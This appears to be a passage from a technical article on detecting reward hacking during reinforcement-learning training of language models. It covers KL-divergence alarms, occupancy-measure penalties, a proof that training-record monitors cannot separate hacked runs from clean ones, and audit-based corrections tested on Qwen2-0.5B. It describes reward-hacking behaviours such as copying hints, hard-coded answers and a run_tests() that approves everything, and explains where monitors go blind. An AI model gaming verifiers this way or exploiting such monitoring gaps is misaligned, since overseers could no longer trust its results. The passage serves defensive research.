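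Suppose an agent chooses 1,000 times per episode between a normal dose and a smaller one, and training raises the smaller dose's share from 50% to 55%. The KL is 0.005 nats per action, which would not stand out on a chart. But the chance that an episode includes more than 525 smaller doses rises from about 5% to about 94%.

The KL summed over the whole episode is 5 nats, so a chart of the total would show the change. Engineers who train agents should therefore plot KL per episode as well as per token. The total still doesn't show whether the outcome changed, since 5 nats of harmless rewording would look the same.

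Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring the divergence between the situations and actions that each policy visits, which they call its occupancy measure. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r over what the reference policy visits, and prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in units of its standard deviation for each reward. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, calculated by dividing the new policy's visit frequencies by the reference policy's, averaging that ratio over what the new policy visits and subtracting 1. It penalises visits to situations that are very rare under the reference policy much more than KL does. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At a χ² of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than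 the reference. The paper also shows that penalties on action probabilities can almost never give a general guarantee of this kind.

The table shows the median true reward in four simulations, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL between actions | KL between visited situations and actions | χ² between visited situations and actions |
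|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Penalising KL between actions prevented the worst hacking in all four experiments, but it barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic simulation and didn't improve on it in glucose control. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and an engineer usually can't measure true reward. The experiments also tested penalties rather than alarms.

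The two kinds of divergence are the same for a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, so this gap doesn't affect most of the runs discussed so far. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. They estimated the divergence between visited situations by training a second network to tell which policy a situation came from. An alarm could use the same method, but engineers would have to keep running the reference policy in the environment to supply examples.

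### Hacks that grow along with correct answers

An exploit can also spread without adding any KL of its own. When hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, the tilted policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy. Li and colleagues point out that the KL coefficient therefore doesn't change the hacks' share of accepted responses to each prompt.

The KL then depends only on how often the reference policy's responses pass. Suppose 1% of its responses to a hard prompt pass and half of those are hacks. When training makes every response pass, KL reaches ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats and half of all responses are hacks. If all the passing responses had been correct, KL would have followed the same curve to 4.6 nats.

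The overall hack share can rise in such a run even though it stays constant on every prompt. Suppose a second, easier prompt has a 50% pass rate, and 2% of its passing responses are hacks. Before training, hacks make up 2.9% of all passing responses to the two prompts. When every response passes, they make up 26%, because the hard prompt now contributes as many passing responses as the easy one. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would add 5.7 percentage points to the overall hack share in their multiplication experiment. A rise in the overall share therefore doesn't show that training favours hacks over correct answers.

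The odds of a hack over a correct answer stay constant only when both earn the same reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, gives the general rule. If a hack earns Δ more than a correct answer, the optimal policy's odds are exp(Δ/β) times the reference policy's. With β = 0.1, a judge that scores hacks 0.3 points higher makes the odds about 20 times as high.

Real training also departs from the optimum because all prompts share one network. For a simplified version of training, Li and colleagues derive that a wrong answer tends to gain on correct ones while the share of its probability on prompts where the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can become more common early and less common later. They caution that this condition covers only one of several forces of similar size.

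With GRPO and groups of eight, the hack share fell by 10 points when the verifier accepted a wrong answer on only one of the 64 prompts, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64. This amplification should increase KL. In the earlier example of a hack that earns the same reward as a correct answer, the odds between the two stay constant, which caps the hack rate at 1% and KL at 2.3 nats. If sharing the hack across prompts raises its rate to 80%, KL reaches 5.5 nats. A growth alarm might catch the additional 3.2 nats if they arrive quickly, but it can't catch hacks that grow only in proportion to correct answers.

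A KL penalty can do harm because it pulls the policy back towards the reference odds. When Li and colleagues raised β to 0.3 for the wrong answers accepted on only one prompt, the hack share returned to its starting level instead of falling by 10 points, and accuracy dropped from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some of that loss probably comes from weaker learning. At β = 0.3, if 5% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt pass, the optimal policy's pass rate on that prompt is only 60%.

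### Why the training record cannot settle the question

Moya and colleagues prove a broader limit. They consider a monitor that has access to the complete training record, including every prompt, response, reward, weight, probability and gradient. The verifier accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. The monitor has no other information about correctness.

The proof compares a clean case, where every response the verifier accepts is correct, with a hacked case, where the same verifier accepts some wrong responses.

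1. Start a run in each case from the same weights, with the same random seed.
2. Both runs draw the same prompt, and the two identical policies write the same response.
3. The verifier gives both responses the same reward, because its checks don't depend on which case is true.
4. The optimiser makes the same update in both runs, so the policies are still identical and the next step begins at step 2.

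The two records therefore match at every step. KL growth is calculated from probabilities in the record, so its curve is the same in both runs, as is anything else calculated from the record, including ln β. An alarm fires in both runs or in neither. Over many random seeds, its detection rate in the hacked case equals its false-alarm rate in the clean case. An alarm that catches 95% of the hacked runs also fires in 95% of the matching clean ones, and a stricter threshold lowers both rates equally.

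The grid-colouring program in Deng and colleagues' experiments, which stored answers for three grid sizes, would be correct if users only ever needed those sizes. The tests, the rewards and the KL curve would not change.

Knowing that some hacks exist doesn't help a monitor find them either. Moya and colleagues take a case in which some accepted responses are correct and others are hacks, then swap which are which. The record stays the same, so the monitor labels each response the same way in both cases and is wrong about it in one of them.

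KL penalties face the same limit. If training starts from the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, a penalty with coefficient β keeps cumulative KL below (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial pass rate. By Pinsker's inequality, this also bounds how far the hack rate can rise. But if p is 20%, guaranteeing a rise of less than 10 percentage points would require β = 40, at which the policy would learn almost nothing.

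### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of correct and wrong labels. Moya and colleagues say that a monitor may still succeed on a particular task, and that knowledge of the task can exclude some assignments. For example, the training record may contain the code of a home-made run_tests() that approves everything, but a reader needs knowledge from outside the record to recognise it as a cheat.

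KL growth could be informative in the same way if real hacks and real skills usually produce different curves. Suppose policies hack in a quarter of runs, and that KL surges in 80% of those runs and in 20% of the others. An alarm then raises the chance that a run contains hacking from 25% to 57%. The proof doesn't contradict this, because the 80% and 20% would come from earlier runs that people had checked. No one has published such rates for KL growth, and they might not transfer to a new task, where hacks could be common in the reference policy or skills could arrive suddenly.

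### Audits

An audit reveals whether one accepted response is actually correct, which is information the training record lacks. Each result rules out every assignment that contradicts it.

Moya and colleagues tested audits on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one error in the earlier pairs, so copying it was a hack. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO on 320 responses with no KL penalty.

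They also tried correcting each GRPO update. The correction uses the audits to estimate which weight change would make hacks less likely, removes the part that would alter the pass rate, and applies the rest. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct responses | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
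| GRPO with correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| GRPO with correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

GRPO alone raised the pass rate from 69.5% to 99.4% but nearly eliminated correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses, only 72 audits per run, prevented this. A simpler correction that kept the effect on the pass rate was slower at first but did just as well by the end.

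The paper doesn't report KL, but we can calculate a minimum from the table. If we sort responses into correct, hacked and rejected, KL from the starting policy is at least 0.8 nats after GRPO alone, which learned to cheat, and at least 1.0 after GRPO with full auditing, which learned the task. The audited policy therefore moved further on this measure, though the total KL could be higher in either run.

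This was an easy test for audits because every audit label was correct and hacks made up 39% of responses at the start, so the first few audits would usually find one. When only one response in a thousand is a hack, 64 audits have a 6% chance of finding any.

### Using the alarm to decide when to audit

A KL alarm can't identify a hack, but it can tell engineers when extra audits are likely to be worthwhile. One scheme would combine a low constant rate of auditing with a larger check after each alarm:

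1. Audit one randomly chosen accepted response at every training step. This covers exploits that add little KL. When the format bias in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments went from 20% to 30% of top-scoring responses over 140 steps, about 35 of 140 such audits would have found it.
2. When the alarm fires, audit 60 accepted responses from the current batch. In the one-exploit run, 29% of rollouts hack when the 20-step slope alarm fires, so the audit should find 17 or more.
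3. If none of the 60 is a hack, conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted responses are hacks, and treat the surge as ordinary learning.

With a false alarm about once in 740 steps, the extra checks would add only about 8% to the cost of the constant audits.

Engineers could also audit the responses with the highest log-ratios more often. To estimate the overall hack rate fairly, they would count each hack they find as 1/ρ hacks, where ρ is the probability of auditing that response. Moya and colleagues use the same weighting in their correction. The weighting works only if every accepted response has some chance of an audit, and very small values of ρ make the estimate noisy.

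The auditor also needs information that the verifier lacks. Hidden tests, a human expert or a careful reading of the task can provide it. A language model that makes the same mistakes as the verifier would approve the same hacks, and Moya and colleagues' proof would then apply to the two together.
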